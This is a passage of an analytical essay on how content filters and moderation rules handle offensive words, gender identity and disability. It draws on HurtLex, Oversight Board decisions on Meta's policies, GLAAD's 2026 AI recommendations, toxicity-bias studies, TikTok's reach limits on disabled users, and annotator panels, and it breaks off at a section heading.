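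In Italian, *finocchio* is fennel, a station on the Rome metro and an offensive word for a gay man. The HurtLex team labelled each meaning of such words separately before translating the list into other languages. In a first trial with three labels, two experts agreed on 87.6% of meanings. The team then split the middle label in two, to distinguish neutral words that people use as insults from words with negative associations, such as "criminal". With four labels, two other experts agreed on only 61%. The team published a narrow version of the list with only the offensive meanings and a broader one, so users at least know that there is a choice.

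The team also checked the list against about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and ethnic minorities. Words for crime and immoral behaviour appeared in 45% of them. But words such as "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" were much rarer in the more hateful, aggressive or offensive tweets, so a filter that blocked them would mostly have caught the milder ones.

HurtLex worked better as one input to a decision than as the sole basis for it. In a 2018 contest to detect misogyny, a team from Turin gave a trained classifier the HurtLex categories that appeared in each tweet, and the classifier came first in both English and Spanish at telling misogynous tweets from others.

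### When a list is the fairer tool

Looking up a word takes a tiny fraction of the computing a language model needs, so a small charity can afford to check every comment on its website. A list also gives the same verdict every time until someone edits it, whereas OpenAI's upgrades can change a verdict even when the rules stay the same. If the charity publishes its list, a writer can find out which word caused the problem and argue that it shouldn't be on the list. Removing one bad entry takes seconds and affects nothing else.

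These advantages matter most where there is little context to read and the listed words have few innocent uses, as with usernames and car number plates. A model's judgment of what a driver meant by seven characters is mostly a guess, while a published list at least treats every driver alike. Lists are also fair when people choose the words for themselves, as when someone recovering from an eating disorder mutes diet terms in her own feed. And a list does less harm if a match only sends the text to a person for review, since the museum's curator could approve the caption in a few seconds.

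A word list is a poor choice for long texts, for words that name a subject, and for any setting where a match silently deletes something. C4 used one in all three situations. Keeping a list secret also makes it much less fair, because people can't challenge entries they don't know about.

### What a model makes harder to see

The obvious remedy for a crude list is a trained classifier that reads the whole sentence. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared the two on web pages from 2024 that mentioned named people. They recorded what share of the sentences each filter removed. These are the results for people of Western origin:

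| Filter | Sentences about men removed | Sentences about women removed |
|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| A list derived from Hatebase, a database of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| A classifier built with FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |

All three classifiers removed much less than the C4 list, which is an improvement if most of what the list removed was harmless. But two of them had a larger gender imbalance. The C4 list removed sentences about women at almost twice the rate of sentences about men, the FastText classifier at three times the rate, and profanity-check at four times. Some of this imbalance may be justified, because people write a lot of abusive and sexual material about women, and the study didn't check whether each removed sentence was harmful.

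With a word list, a critic can trace such a gap to particular entries, count how many sentences each one removes and propose deleting the worst. A classifier's judgments are spread across numbers that no reader can interpret directly, so a critic has to infer its patterns from how it scores a large set of test sentences, as Fasching and Lelkes did.

Companies have also become less open about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers once released their filtering methods for others to examine, but now tend to describe them in a sentence or two. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text.

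A hidden list is still easier to investigate than a hidden model. Dolan-Gavitt could decode Copilot's list because it consisted of 1,170 separate items, each either present or absent. If GitHub replaced it with a classifier trained to avoid the same embarrassing suggestions, the word "gender" might still make a suggestion less likely, but no one could find or delete an entry for it.

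## How the rules define sex and gender

Someone has to decide who counts as female or as a woman before a filter can apply a ban on "female nipples" or a rule about women's toilets. People disagree about whether "woman" refers to a person's sex, to their gender identity (their own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither) or to a social position, as Haslanger proposed. Filter rules hardly ever use the third meaning, because a photograph doesn't show a person's place in a social hierarchy. The conflict in rules on nudity, hate and slurs is between the first two.

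People who call themselves gender-critical hold that a woman is an adult human female. They believe that sex is a fact about bodies that feelings and documents do not change, and that it matters for privacy, safety and fair sport. They can believe this and still want transgender people to live free of abuse. In the public comments on the Oversight Board's page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a commenter from the United Kingdom wrote, "There is no judgment or hatred implied in stating factual reality."

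People with a trans-inclusive view hold that trans women are women. Some base this on gender identity, which they think each person knows better than any stranger does. Others base it on how a person lives and how other people treat her. On this view, someone who calls a trans woman a man is wrong about her and encourages others to treat her as an impostor.

Pluralists think the word "woman" has more than one legitimate meaning and that the purpose should decide which one applies. Anatomy may determine the meaning for a doctor but not for a colleague choosing a pronoun. Both of the other camps can object that this doesn't resolve the dispute, since they also disagree about the purpose of a women's changing room or a women's race.

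### Who has female nipples?

In 2021 and 2022, an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary published two Instagram posts with pictures of themselves bare-chested with their nipples covered. Meta removed both posts. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) overturned the removals.

Meta's rule at the time banned uncovered female nipples except in contexts such as breastfeeding, health and protest, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024). Internal guidance also told reviewers to allow nipples in an "explicitly female-to-male transgender, non-binary or gender-neutral context", regardless of breast size or shape. A user's statement about their gender identity was enough to establish this context. The Board found that the couple's pictures didn't break the nudity rule and wouldn't have even with the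 nipples uncovered.

The Board lists both as cases about sexual solicitation, so they say more about how confusing Meta's rules were than about whom Meta considered female. But they led the Board to examine the nudity rule, and the difficulty is easy to see if one applies a plain ban on "female nipples", without Meta's exceptions, under three different tests:

| Person pictured bare-chested | Test: sex | Test: gender identity | Test: appearance |
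|---|---|---|---|
| A trans man who hasn't had chest surgery | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| A trans woman who has grown breasts on hormones | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| A non-binary person whose birth certificate says "female" | Forbidden | No clear answer | Depends on the chest |
| A man with enlarged breasts | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly forbidden |

None of the tests works well. People who want the ban usually want to avoid seeing breasts, and the test by sex would still show them the trans woman's breasts. The test by gender identity depends on something a photograph doesn't show. The test by appearance comes closest to what viewers object to, but it makes moderators guess. Euronews (2023) quotes the Board's complaint that the rule assumed a binary view of gender and forced reviewers to make "rapid and subjective assessments of sex and gender", which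 the Board considered impractical at scale.

An image filter can classify people only by their appearance unless it also reads the caption. Global Voices' *Built for all?* (2025) argues that software can't detect how people understand their gender from how they look or speak. Someone who thinks the rule is about sex can reply that the filter doesn't need to detect gender identity. But it would still have to guess sex from appearance, and it would misclassify some women with flat chests and some men with large ones.

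The Board asked Meta for clear criteria that respect human rights, but Meta's rules still seem to treat women's chests differently from men's. In its progress report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still considering whether to publish an exception that allows pictures of bare-chested Indigenous women in some circumstances. It would hardly need one if its nudity rule no longer distinguished between the sexes. Under the Board's proposed wording, applying the exception would also require judging whether the nudity reflects "socially accepted custom and belief".

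### Meta's changes of January 2025

Meta's hate policy lists both sex and gender identity as protected characteristics, so it can protect a trans woman without deciding whether she is a woman. In January 2025 the company loosened several parts of that policy. PolitiFact quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

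The Meta policy now allows calls to exclude people by sex or gender from spaces commonly limited that way, such as toilets, sports leagues and some schools. The published exception previously covered only health and support groups. Meta also deleted several examples of dehumanising speech from the policy, including descriptions of women as household objects and of transgender people as "it".

The most disputed change is an exception to Meta's ban on calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic. Meta now allows such claims when they are "based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate about "transgenderism and homosexuality" and the casual use of words like "weird".

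The exception also depends on the undefined word "gender." If it means gender identity, users may write that trans women are mentally ill but not that women are. If it also covers sex, they may write both. Meta doesn't specify in the published text which meaning it intends.

Supporters of the exception can argue that people disagree, on medical and religious grounds, about whether being transgender involves a disorder, and that a platform shouldn't forbid one side's answer. Opponents can reply that people also disagree about whether religious belief is a delusion, yet Meta removes posts that call Muslims or Christians mentally ill. They can add that people can discuss a diagnosis without telling a stranger that she is sick. A supporter who accepts the comparison with religion could argue for extending the exception to it, while an opponent would use the comparison to argue for removing the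 exception.

### Is misgendering an attack?

Calling a trans woman "he" or "a man" is misgendering, although gender-critical people often reject that term because they think those words describe her sex correctly. Whether misgendering breaks Meta's rules depends on whom the post is about.

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (April 2025) examines two video posts. In the first, a woman confronts a transgender woman in a women's bathroom at an American university. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The second shows a transgender girl winning a girls' state championship race. Its caption names her, calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl" and uses male pronouns. The posts had about 43,000 and 140,000 views, respectively. Meta left both up, and a majority of the Board upheld those decisions.

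The Board's members all agreed that neither post broke the new hate policy. They disagreed about the old one, which had banned statements that a protected group doesn't exist. Meta said denying someone's membership of a group is different from denying that the group exists. The majority agreed, and thought only a broader claim, such as saying nobody is transgender, would have broken the rule. The minority thought the words "who thinks he's a girl" presented every transgender identity as a delusion.

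The Bullying and Harassment policy, by contrast, forbids "claims about gender identity", and Meta confirmed that this includes misgendering. But a private adult has to report the post herself. The woman in the bathroom hadn't done so, and Meta said it would have found a violation if she had. Children aged 13 and over don't need to report posts themselves. The ban doesn't protect adult public figures or children whom Meta considers "voluntary" public figures.

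Meta classed the runner as a voluntary public figure because she was in the news and had spoken to a school newspaper the year before about her transition. The whole Board found that the interview wasn't enough to make her one. The majority still agreed with Meta's classification because she had chosen to compete in a state championship when she was already attracting attention. The minority answered that this forced a child in her position to either give up the sport or face the bullies.

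The majority and minority split over what the posts might cause. The minority pointed to rising violence against transgender people and the account's large following, and concluded that the posts contributed to an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. The majority accepted that transgender people face violence but didn't think the posts called for it. It added that human rights law doesn't forbid basing access to bathrooms or sports on biological sex, and that arguing for such a policy therefore can't by itself be incitement. Some members of the majority thought Meta was free to ban misgendering if it did so clearly and consistently, but wasn't required to.

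The majority's reading of human rights law allows a company to tolerate misgendering, and the members who gave that last opinion think it also allows a company to forbid misgendering. A company writing a filter's rules therefore can't present either choice as legally required.

### "Transgenderism"

The Board also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from its policy, arguing that the word suggests being transgender is an ideology. It proposed "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" instead. The LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD marks the word with "[sic]" when it quotes the policy.

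The Board's wording uses "gender identity" only to name the topic of a debate, and people can debate whether something exists. Someone who considers belief in gender identity an ideology may still say that the term assumes what is in dispute, and may think "transgenderism" describes that belief accurately. But "transgenderism" is harder for the other side to accept, because many transgender people hear it as a claim that they follow a doctrine.

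In June 2025, Meta replied on its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that clear rules may sometimes need language that offends some people, but it promised to consider other wording. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still assessing whether the change was feasible. The word was still in the policy in late November 2026.

### "Cisgender" and "TERF"

Tech Policy Press published criticism of Meta for new rules that allow extreme anti-trans slurs. Meta's published policy still forbids slurs, which it defines as words that "inherently" create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation because of a protected characteristic, often because of a history of oppression and violence. The policy doesn't list these words, so users and advertisers can't tell from it which ones Meta counts as slurs.

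Each side in the gender dispute regards one of the other's words as an insult. "Cisgender" describes someone whose gender identity matches their sex. People who use it consider it the plain counterpart of "transgender", as "heterosexual" is of "homosexual". People who object say it forces them to accept the theory that everyone has a gender identity, and that it is often said with contempt. "TERF" stands for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist". Some people use it to describe a political position. Those it's aimed at mostly prefer "gender-critical", and say that "TERF" is used in threats and that many of them aren't radical feminists.

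Meta's definition doesn't clearly make "cisgender" or "TERF" a slur. "Cisgender" refers to a protected characteristic, since Meta protects all gender identities, but the word has no comparable history of oppression behind it. "TERF" refers to an opinion, which Meta doesn't protect. It could qualify only if moderators treated it as a stand-in for "woman", as they sometimes treat "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew". A platform that also protected philosophical beliefs might classify "TERF" differently, even if people used the word the same way.

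Several other criteria are possible:

- *Objection.* A word is a slur if most of the people it describes object to it. "TERF" would probably qualify. "Cisgender" might not, because many people accept the label or have no opinion about it, but someone would have to ask them.
- *A neutral alternative.* A word is a slur if it adds contempt to something that a neutral word already expresses. "Gender-critical" is the obvious alternative to "TERF". For "cisgender", one side would suggest "not transgender", and the other would say that "woman" or "man" is enough.
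- *History.* A word is a slur if people have used it while persecuting a group. This excludes "cisgender" but can keep a word on a list after its targets have adopted it. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) says that AI systems have started to block "queer" for this reason, though it gives no figures.
- *Use.* A word is a slur if people mostly use it to abuse someone.

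The last criterion is the fairest for these two words, because neither side can know the result in advance. A platform could take 1,000 recent posts containing each word, have annotators from both sides mark the abusive ones, and list a word if more than, say, 80% of its posts were marked. The platform might still list one word and not the other, but it would have applied the same test to both. The annotators may bring some of the dispute into the labelling, for example by disagreeing about whether "typical TERF argument" is abuse or a complaint about an argument. The platform could publish how often they disagreed.

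It may be better to list neither "cisgender" nor "TERF", since a word list would also block a medical leaflet that compares cisgender and transgender patients, or a woman's complaint that someone called her a TERF.

### The 2026 recommendations for AI companies

In June 2026 GLAAD extended the argument from social networks to AI systems with *Build for Everyone*, which says that "neutrality is no longer an option" and tells companies to "moderate hate, not identity". GLAAD wants filters to keep up with new slurs and coded insults without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression, and it wants trained people to make the final decision where harm is possible.

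Its best example against neutrality is an April 2025 test of Llama 4, which Meta had promised would present both sides of contentious issues. When asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model listed conversion therapy (attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity) among the approaches that some people explore. GLAAD says that every major American medical and mental health organisation has condemned the practice. Meta bans posts that offer it. The test shows that a company can contradict its own rules by trying to be even-handed, though one answer from an older model doesn't show how common the problem was.

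The recommendations in *Build for Everyone* are less helpful on the disputed cases. They don't specify whether "trans women are male" is hate or a legitimate opinion, although GLAAD described the two videos as anti-transgender hate and harassment in its statement on the April 2025 decisions. A filter team that followed the recommendations would still have to write its own definition of hate.

GLAAD also cites researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who warn that an AI model used in healthcare could give a transgender woman irrelevant or harmful advice if it rigidly associates "woman" with "uterus" or "estrogen". It could also misjudge other women, such as those who have gone through menopause or had a hysterectomy.

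*Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression* (Segrest, 2026), an article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, presents the recommendations as a double standard. Its summary says the warning concerns a "man who thinks he's a woman". The charge of a double standard has some force wherever a rule leaves "hate" undefined, because whoever defines it can protect one side's speech and remove the other's. GLAAD can reply that an attack on gay people and a gay person describing their own life aren't two sides of one debate, so treating them differently is no more biased than removing racist abuse while allowing Black history. That reply is persuasive for abuse, but it doesn't settle how to treat a civil statement that sex determines who is a woman.

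Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes that the problems GLAAD describes, including the suppression of legitimate speech, also affect other minorities and "groups in political disfavor". Those groups could include people with gender-critical views at some companies.

The medical example is easier to resolve than the argument around it suggests. The Oxford researchers count transgender women as women and Segrest does not, but both could accept a health chatbot that asks patients which organs they have and which hormones they take.

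### Rules that leave the question open

Filter rules can often describe what matters instead of a category of people. "Women are vermin" is hate whatever "woman" means. Meta's exception for single-sex spaces doesn't define the word, so one swimming club can campaign for a rule based on sex and another for a rule based on gender identity. People who think trans women need women's toilets for their safety will still see the exception as taking a side, because it allows campaigns to keep trans women out.

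A nudity rule can avoid the question of a person's sex by treating all nipples alike. But banning them all removes pictures of shirtless men on beaches, and allowing them all shows users more nudity than many of them want. A rule against *sexualised* nudity comes closer to what most people object to, but moderators then have to judge whether a picture is erotic instead of guessing the person's sex, and they may disagree about that just as often.

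A platform could address misgendering by forbidding users to keep calling a particular person by a term that person has asked them not to use. The rule would apply equally to users who keep calling a trans woman "he" and users who keep calling a woman "cis" or a "TERF" after she has objected. It would not restrict general claims about sex and gender. Gender-critical users may object that avoiding a pronoun still forces them to hide what they believe, while trans-inclusive users may object that general claims do much of the harm.

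Such a rule also makes the target responsible for reporting, as Meta's bullying policy does. When many people report the same post, Meta's system may select one report to represent them, and the Board feared that the target's own report could get lost. It recommended prioritizing the report most likely to come from the target and letting people name trusted accounts to report for them. Meta answered that reporting on someone's behalf is technically difficult and open to abuse, but agreed to look into it.

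A chatbot's output filter can't rely on reports, because it checks a draft before the person described has seen it. Its operator could set it to allow arguments for either view of what a woman is and to block drafts that insult a named private person. But if a user asks for a news item about the runner, the chatbot still has to choose a pronoun or repeat her name in every sentence. Repeating the name reads badly, and some readers on both sides will notice that the chatbot is avoiding a pronoun.

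## How the rules treat disability

The marchers in the museum's caption wanted ramps, and buses they could board. They attributed their disability to barriers such as steps rather than to their bodies, which is one position in an old dispute about what disability is. Filter rules often reflect a position in this dispute too, through their definitions, approved words and severity scales.

### The medical and social models

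On the medical model, a disability is an impairment, something in a person's body or mind that doesn't work as it does in most people. A man can't get into the library because his legs are paralysed, and the natural response is to treat him. On the social model, he can't get in because the library has steps. He has an impairment, but the steps are what disable him, and a ramp would solve the problem without changing him.

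Critics of the medical model say that it presents disabled people as faulty, and that societies guided by it fund cures but don't remove barriers such as steps. Critics of the social model, many of them disabled, reply that removing barriers doesn't relieve chronic pain or exhaustion, and that people can want a cure without thinking less of themselves. The World Health Organization's classification of disability combines the two models.

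*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of language models, openly adopts the social model. Disabled contributors helped develop it and could veto any category they didn't recognise as harm. One of the 12 harms it lists is encouraging someone to mask a disability. Suppose an autistic man asks a chatbot how to get through a job interview, and it tells him to practise eye contact. On the social model, the employer should stop caring about eye contact, and the man shouldn't have to change. He may agree and still want the advice, because the employer is unlikely to change before his interview.

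A definition of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, can also contain a contested value judgment. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) gave participants a definition from a Chicago disability organisation that traces ableism to the assumption that disabled people require "fixing". A filter built on that definition could flag a passage in which a father hopes for a cure for his daughter's muscular dystrophy. He may think she needs fixing, or he may just want her to live longer.

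### "Person with autism" or "autistic person"?

People who prefer "person with autism" want to put the person before the diagnosis. Many autistic adults prefer "autistic person" because they consider autism part of who they are and see no reason to distance themselves from it. Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier research that preferences vary by community and that neither form suits everyone.

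A list of approved terms must include "person with autism", "autistic person" or both. When Smith and colleagues asked disabled people to mark ableist language in short stories, the combined notes included an objection that the phrase "a talented software engineer with autism" ignored the autistic community's preference. Style guides had recommended the "with autism" form for years. A filter trained on these notes would correct a writer who had followed the older advice, or an autistic woman who describes herself as a woman with autism.

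*Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 disabled social media users. One found the word "impaired" disgusting but feared that a filter would silence her friends who called themselves hearing impaired. Translation adds to the problem because, as Kim and colleagues point out, "handicapped" is a government term in French but offensive in English.

A filter that only screens for insults can accept all of these terms, but a chatbot has to choose one when it writes. It could copy the user's wording and use both forms when writing for strangers.

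### How bad is pity?

Heung and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a filter with a slider for the intensity of ableism. One participant said "mildly ableist" sounded like a joke, and compared it to asking someone who had been punched in the face whether the punch was mild. Another said patronising comments bothered him more than open hate, because he could block a hater but felt he had to stop and educate a well-meaning stranger. A filter that ranks slurs as more severe than pity would let through the comments he most wants to avoid.

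Kim and colleagues rate severity on three separate scales: how urgent a response is, what the legal consequences are and how much harm the person suffers. They don't combine the scales, because dangerous cooking advice may break no law, while an argument against letting blind people vote may put nobody in immediate danger. Separate ratings are more informative than a single number, but an operator who wants one threshold for blocking still has to decide how much weight to give each scale.

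### Toxicity scores in 2020

The best-known evidence that filters mishandle disability is now dated. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective, owned by their employer, Google. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people, and measured how much Perspective's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed.

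They had first sorted the phrases with the help of guidelines from three American organisations. Recommended phrases, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by 0.007 on average, and phrases the guidelines advised against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. The first figure is tiny, but it hides larger effects for some disabilities, and the effect could be dramatic in very short sentences:

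| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

A website that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would have blocked the last sentence, as well as "I will fight for people with mental illnesses", which scored 0.54.

The likely cause was the context in which these words appear. In a public collection of online comments, annotators had marked as toxic 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A model trained on such comments can learn to treat any mention of mental illness as a sign of toxicity.

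A reader who accepts the guidelines on approved terms may want "an insane person" to score higher, and would count only the rise for recommended phrases as bias. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledged that their two-way split was crude and reflected American norms. Three years later, *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) still found that disability terms alone worsened the scores from every sentiment and toxicity tool tested.

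### What newer tests found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services as they stood in 2024. Its similar word-swap test had too few sentences about disability to support a conclusion. In its other tests, most of the services often missed hate against disabled people, while Google's text moderation flagged harmless texts about them far too often. On one collection of mostly machine-written statements, OpenAI's service scored 93% at telling hateful from harmless text about disabled people, and Google's scored 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

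Kim and colleagues tested chatbots' answers rather than users' posts, putting 175 prompts to three models released in late 2024 and 2025 (Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4). Two people from a team with experience of disability judged each answer, and another rater settled disagreements. They found 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful. Some harmful answers were to ordinary questions. For example, when a blind user asked how to cook an egg, the answer involved touching a hot pan. *AccessEval* (2025) similarly found that models made more factual errors and used more stereotypes when a question mentioned a disability.

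OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 1% of the answers that Kim and colleagues' raters considered harmful. Much of this failure comes from the list of categories rather than the classifier. Even a perfect classifier using the same list would miss the advice about the hot pan, because it isn't hate, harassment or violence, and OpenAI has no category for pity or bad advice.

None of these newer tests shows whether current filters still penalise a harmless sentence for mentioning a disability. Researchers could check this in an afternoon by repeating the 2020 experiment.

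### How disabled people and AI systems rated the same comments

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate samples of them from 1 to 10, and compared the results with three moderation services and four language models, all since superseded. These are the average ratings of the ableist comments:

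| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled participants | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled participants | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.03 | Not rated |
| Azure's moderation service | 3.39 | Not rated |
| Perspective | 3.34 | Not rated |

The low scores of the three moderation services are hard to interpret. OpenAI's scores, for example, measure confidence, not severity. The participants also received definitions of toxicity and ableism that the language models didn't get.

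On individual comments, the models underrated insults that sound like compliments. Disabled participants rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. The models could also overrate protest. Disabled participants gave an ableism score of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while Claude gave it 6.6.

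Another 40 disabled people reviewed the language models' explanations and often found them vague, clinical or judgmental. In one example, a commenter told someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, that they wouldn't succeed in science. GPT-4's explanation was that the comment reinforced stereotypes. A disabled participant explained that the commenter had ignored the support that could lower the barriers, and that plenty of people with dyscalculia do succeed. The participant's explanation gives the commenter a reason to change their mind.

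Smith and colleagues got a different result in 2026. They showed 106 disabled people two sets of notes on ableism in a story, one written by GPT-4o and one compiled from disabled annotators' comments, and presented both as the work of AI. The participants agreed with the two sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes, liking their consistent, accessible style, and 23.4% preferred the annotators'. The comparison may be unfair to the annotators, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to help merge many people's comments into one text.

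The annotators also agreed only weakly with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 depending on the disability. In one story, a blind woman makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the later participants thought this was ableist because it praised her for something ordinary. A developer who promises that a filter will follow disabled people's judgment would have to choose between that third and the rest.

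### TikTok's hidden users

In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik obtained TikTok's rules for users it considered vulnerable to bullying because of their "physical or mental condition". The examples included autism, Down syndrome and facial disfigurement. Köver and Reuter report in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* that moderators marked such users' videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload. For a German user, that cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million.

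TikTok gave users who seemed especially vulnerable a second mark, "Auto R". Once their videos passed a certain number of views, TikTok removed those videos from the "For You" feed that people see when they open the app. Moderators had about half a minute per video, so they had to guess from a short clip whether a user was autistic.

TikTok's spokeswoman said the company had adopted the rules early on to counter bullying. She said the company had meant well, had never intended the rules as a long-term solution and had realised that the approach was wrong. The rules applied until at least September 2019.

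TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", some disabled, some fat, some gay. One was Annika, a kindergarten worker who posted videos of herself dancing. The danger of harassment was real: when two of her videos went viral, strangers told her to kill herself. Limiting the videos' reach would have reduced the number of such comments, and it takes less work than reading the replies.

TikTok's limit on the audience of disabled users was meant to protect them from bullying, but it also took away everything else an audience brings. Annika said that her new followers saw her as a role model and that this had made her stronger. She learned that she was on the list only when the reporters told her. The rule treated her body as the risk and did not restrict the people who wrote the abusive comments. If TikTok had judged the rule by counting those comments, it would have looked like a success.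 Constantin Grosch, of the German disability group AbilityWatch, argued that measures against bullying should restrict the acts and not the victims. TikTok could have offered the same limit as a setting that Annika could leave off.

### Self-harm rules and assisted dying

Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to encourage suicide, but a rule against it is harder to apply when a woman with motor neurone disease wants help with a letter supporting legal assisted dying, or when a disabled campaigner wants help with one opposing it. Both letters are about disabled people choosing to die, so a filter that reacts to the subject could block either one.

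Disabled people disagree about assisted dying. In 2019 Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, who were both disabled, won a court case in Quebec that led Canada to open assisted dying to people who weren't close to death. Many disability organisations opposed the change. Supporters say that some suffering comes from the body and no service can remove it, and that the person who suffers should decide. Opponents say that people often ask to die because they lack care, money or a decent home, and that a state which offers them death before those things has judged what their lives are worth.

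A company could exempt discussion of assisted dying from its filter's self-harm rule. Opponents would object that the exemption treats a healthy person's wish to die as an emergency and a disabled person's as a choice. Without the exemption, the filter would block arguments for assisted dying and a dying patient's questions about what the law allows.

The rule would be better if it were about acts. It could permit arguments for or against a law and accurate accounts of what the law says, but forbid anyone to urge a particular person to die or to explain how to do it. This would still not settle what to do when a user with chronic pain writes, "Some nights I understand why people choose it." She may be talking to others who know the feeling, or she may be in danger. If the filter blocks her, she loses the people most likely to understand. Allowing the post and showing her a helpline seems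 a smaller mistake than blocking it, though she may find the helpline patronising.

### Filters that users set for themselves

Some harms are too personal for any shared rule to address. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a man recovering from binge-eating disorder who wanted to see his friends' photographs but not the food in them. A platform could not ban food pictures for his sake, but the browser extension Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built can blur or repaint the food and leave the friends visible.

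Most of the people Heung and colleagues interviewed preferred to switch off particular types of ableist comments, such as accusations of faking a disability or sexual remarks, and to see a warning in place of each comment, with the option to read it. Most disliked having AI rewrite an insult more gently, and one called the result "diet ableism". Several wanted to exempt friends, so that a filter wouldn't hide a disabled friend's post because it contained the word "cripple".

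The strongest complaint was that personal filters leave the work to the people being abused. One woman kept adding new spellings of the same insults to her word filter. Another blocked "herbal" after strangers kept offering her miracle cures, then worried about missing comments on herbal tea. Everyone else could still read the abuse, and its author faced no penalty. A filter can also hide a death threat from the person who most needs to know about it. Heung and colleagues agree that personal filters don't excuse a platform from removing ableist hate.

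Ready-made switches would reduce the work, since a user could turn off a whole type of comment at once. The interviews can't show how well this would work in practice, because the participants were reacting to mock-ups. It seems fairly clear, though, that the platform should handle threats and slurs aimed at disabled people, because almost nobody needs a personal setting for them. Pity, unwanted advice and disputed words seem to suit a personal filter much better, because disabled people disagree about them and one person's choice doesn't silence anyone else.

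## How annotators, speakers and thresholds decide the verdict

A rule that lets disabled people call themselves "cripples" has no effect until someone applies it to examples. Suppose a wheelchair user posts a video of her friends with the caption "The cripples have taken over the dance floor." If the platform uses a trained filter, the verdict on her caption depends on several decisions besides the rule. The company writes guidelines, several annotators label each example, and the company combines their answers into one label. A model trained on those labels scores the caption, and the platform blocks the caption if the score is above a threshold.

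She uses "cripples" as a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group say to express pride or belonging. The same sentence could be an insult from a stranger, and annotators usually see only the sentence.

### From guidelines to a single label

Annotators often judge images by criteria that their guidelines don't list. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to rate the harm in AI-generated images and to say whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent. The annotators left 5,372 optional comments, and many raised problems outside those categories, such as distorted faces or a picture that didn't match its prompt. One called an image scary because most people would mistake the red paint in it for blood. Annotators also rated the images as more harmful to other people than to themselves, so if a guideline doesn't specify whose harm counts,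 each annotator has to decide.

The researchers also concluded that guidelines influence the moral reasons annotators give. The evidence for this is weaker because they used GPT-4o to sort the comments by moral theme. In a test on other texts, GPT-4o found only 42% of the passages about care and 20% of those about purity.

The next step, combining the answers, can decide the verdict by itself. Suppose non-disabled annotators (outsiders) flag the dance floor caption 75% of the time and disabled annotators (insiders) flag it 25% of the time. On a panel of eight outsiders and two insiders, the expected number of flags is 8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 6.5 out of ten, or 65%. With four outsiders and six insiders, it is 4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 4.5, or 45%. If the company takes the majority answer, the first panel would typically make the caption an example of hate and the second an example of harmless speech,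 even though the guidelines and each group's opinions are the same in both cases.

Chance also affects the verdict, especially on small panels. Five outsiders who judge independently at that rate would still pass the caption about one time in ten. Whatever the result, a company that keeps only the majority label trains its model without any record that people disagreed about the caption.

It isn't obvious which panel is better. Insiders know how the word is used among friends, and they suffer from both kinds of mistake. But most people who see the caption may be outsiders, and some insiders hate the word and want the platform to remove it no matter who uses it.

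### Choosing a jury

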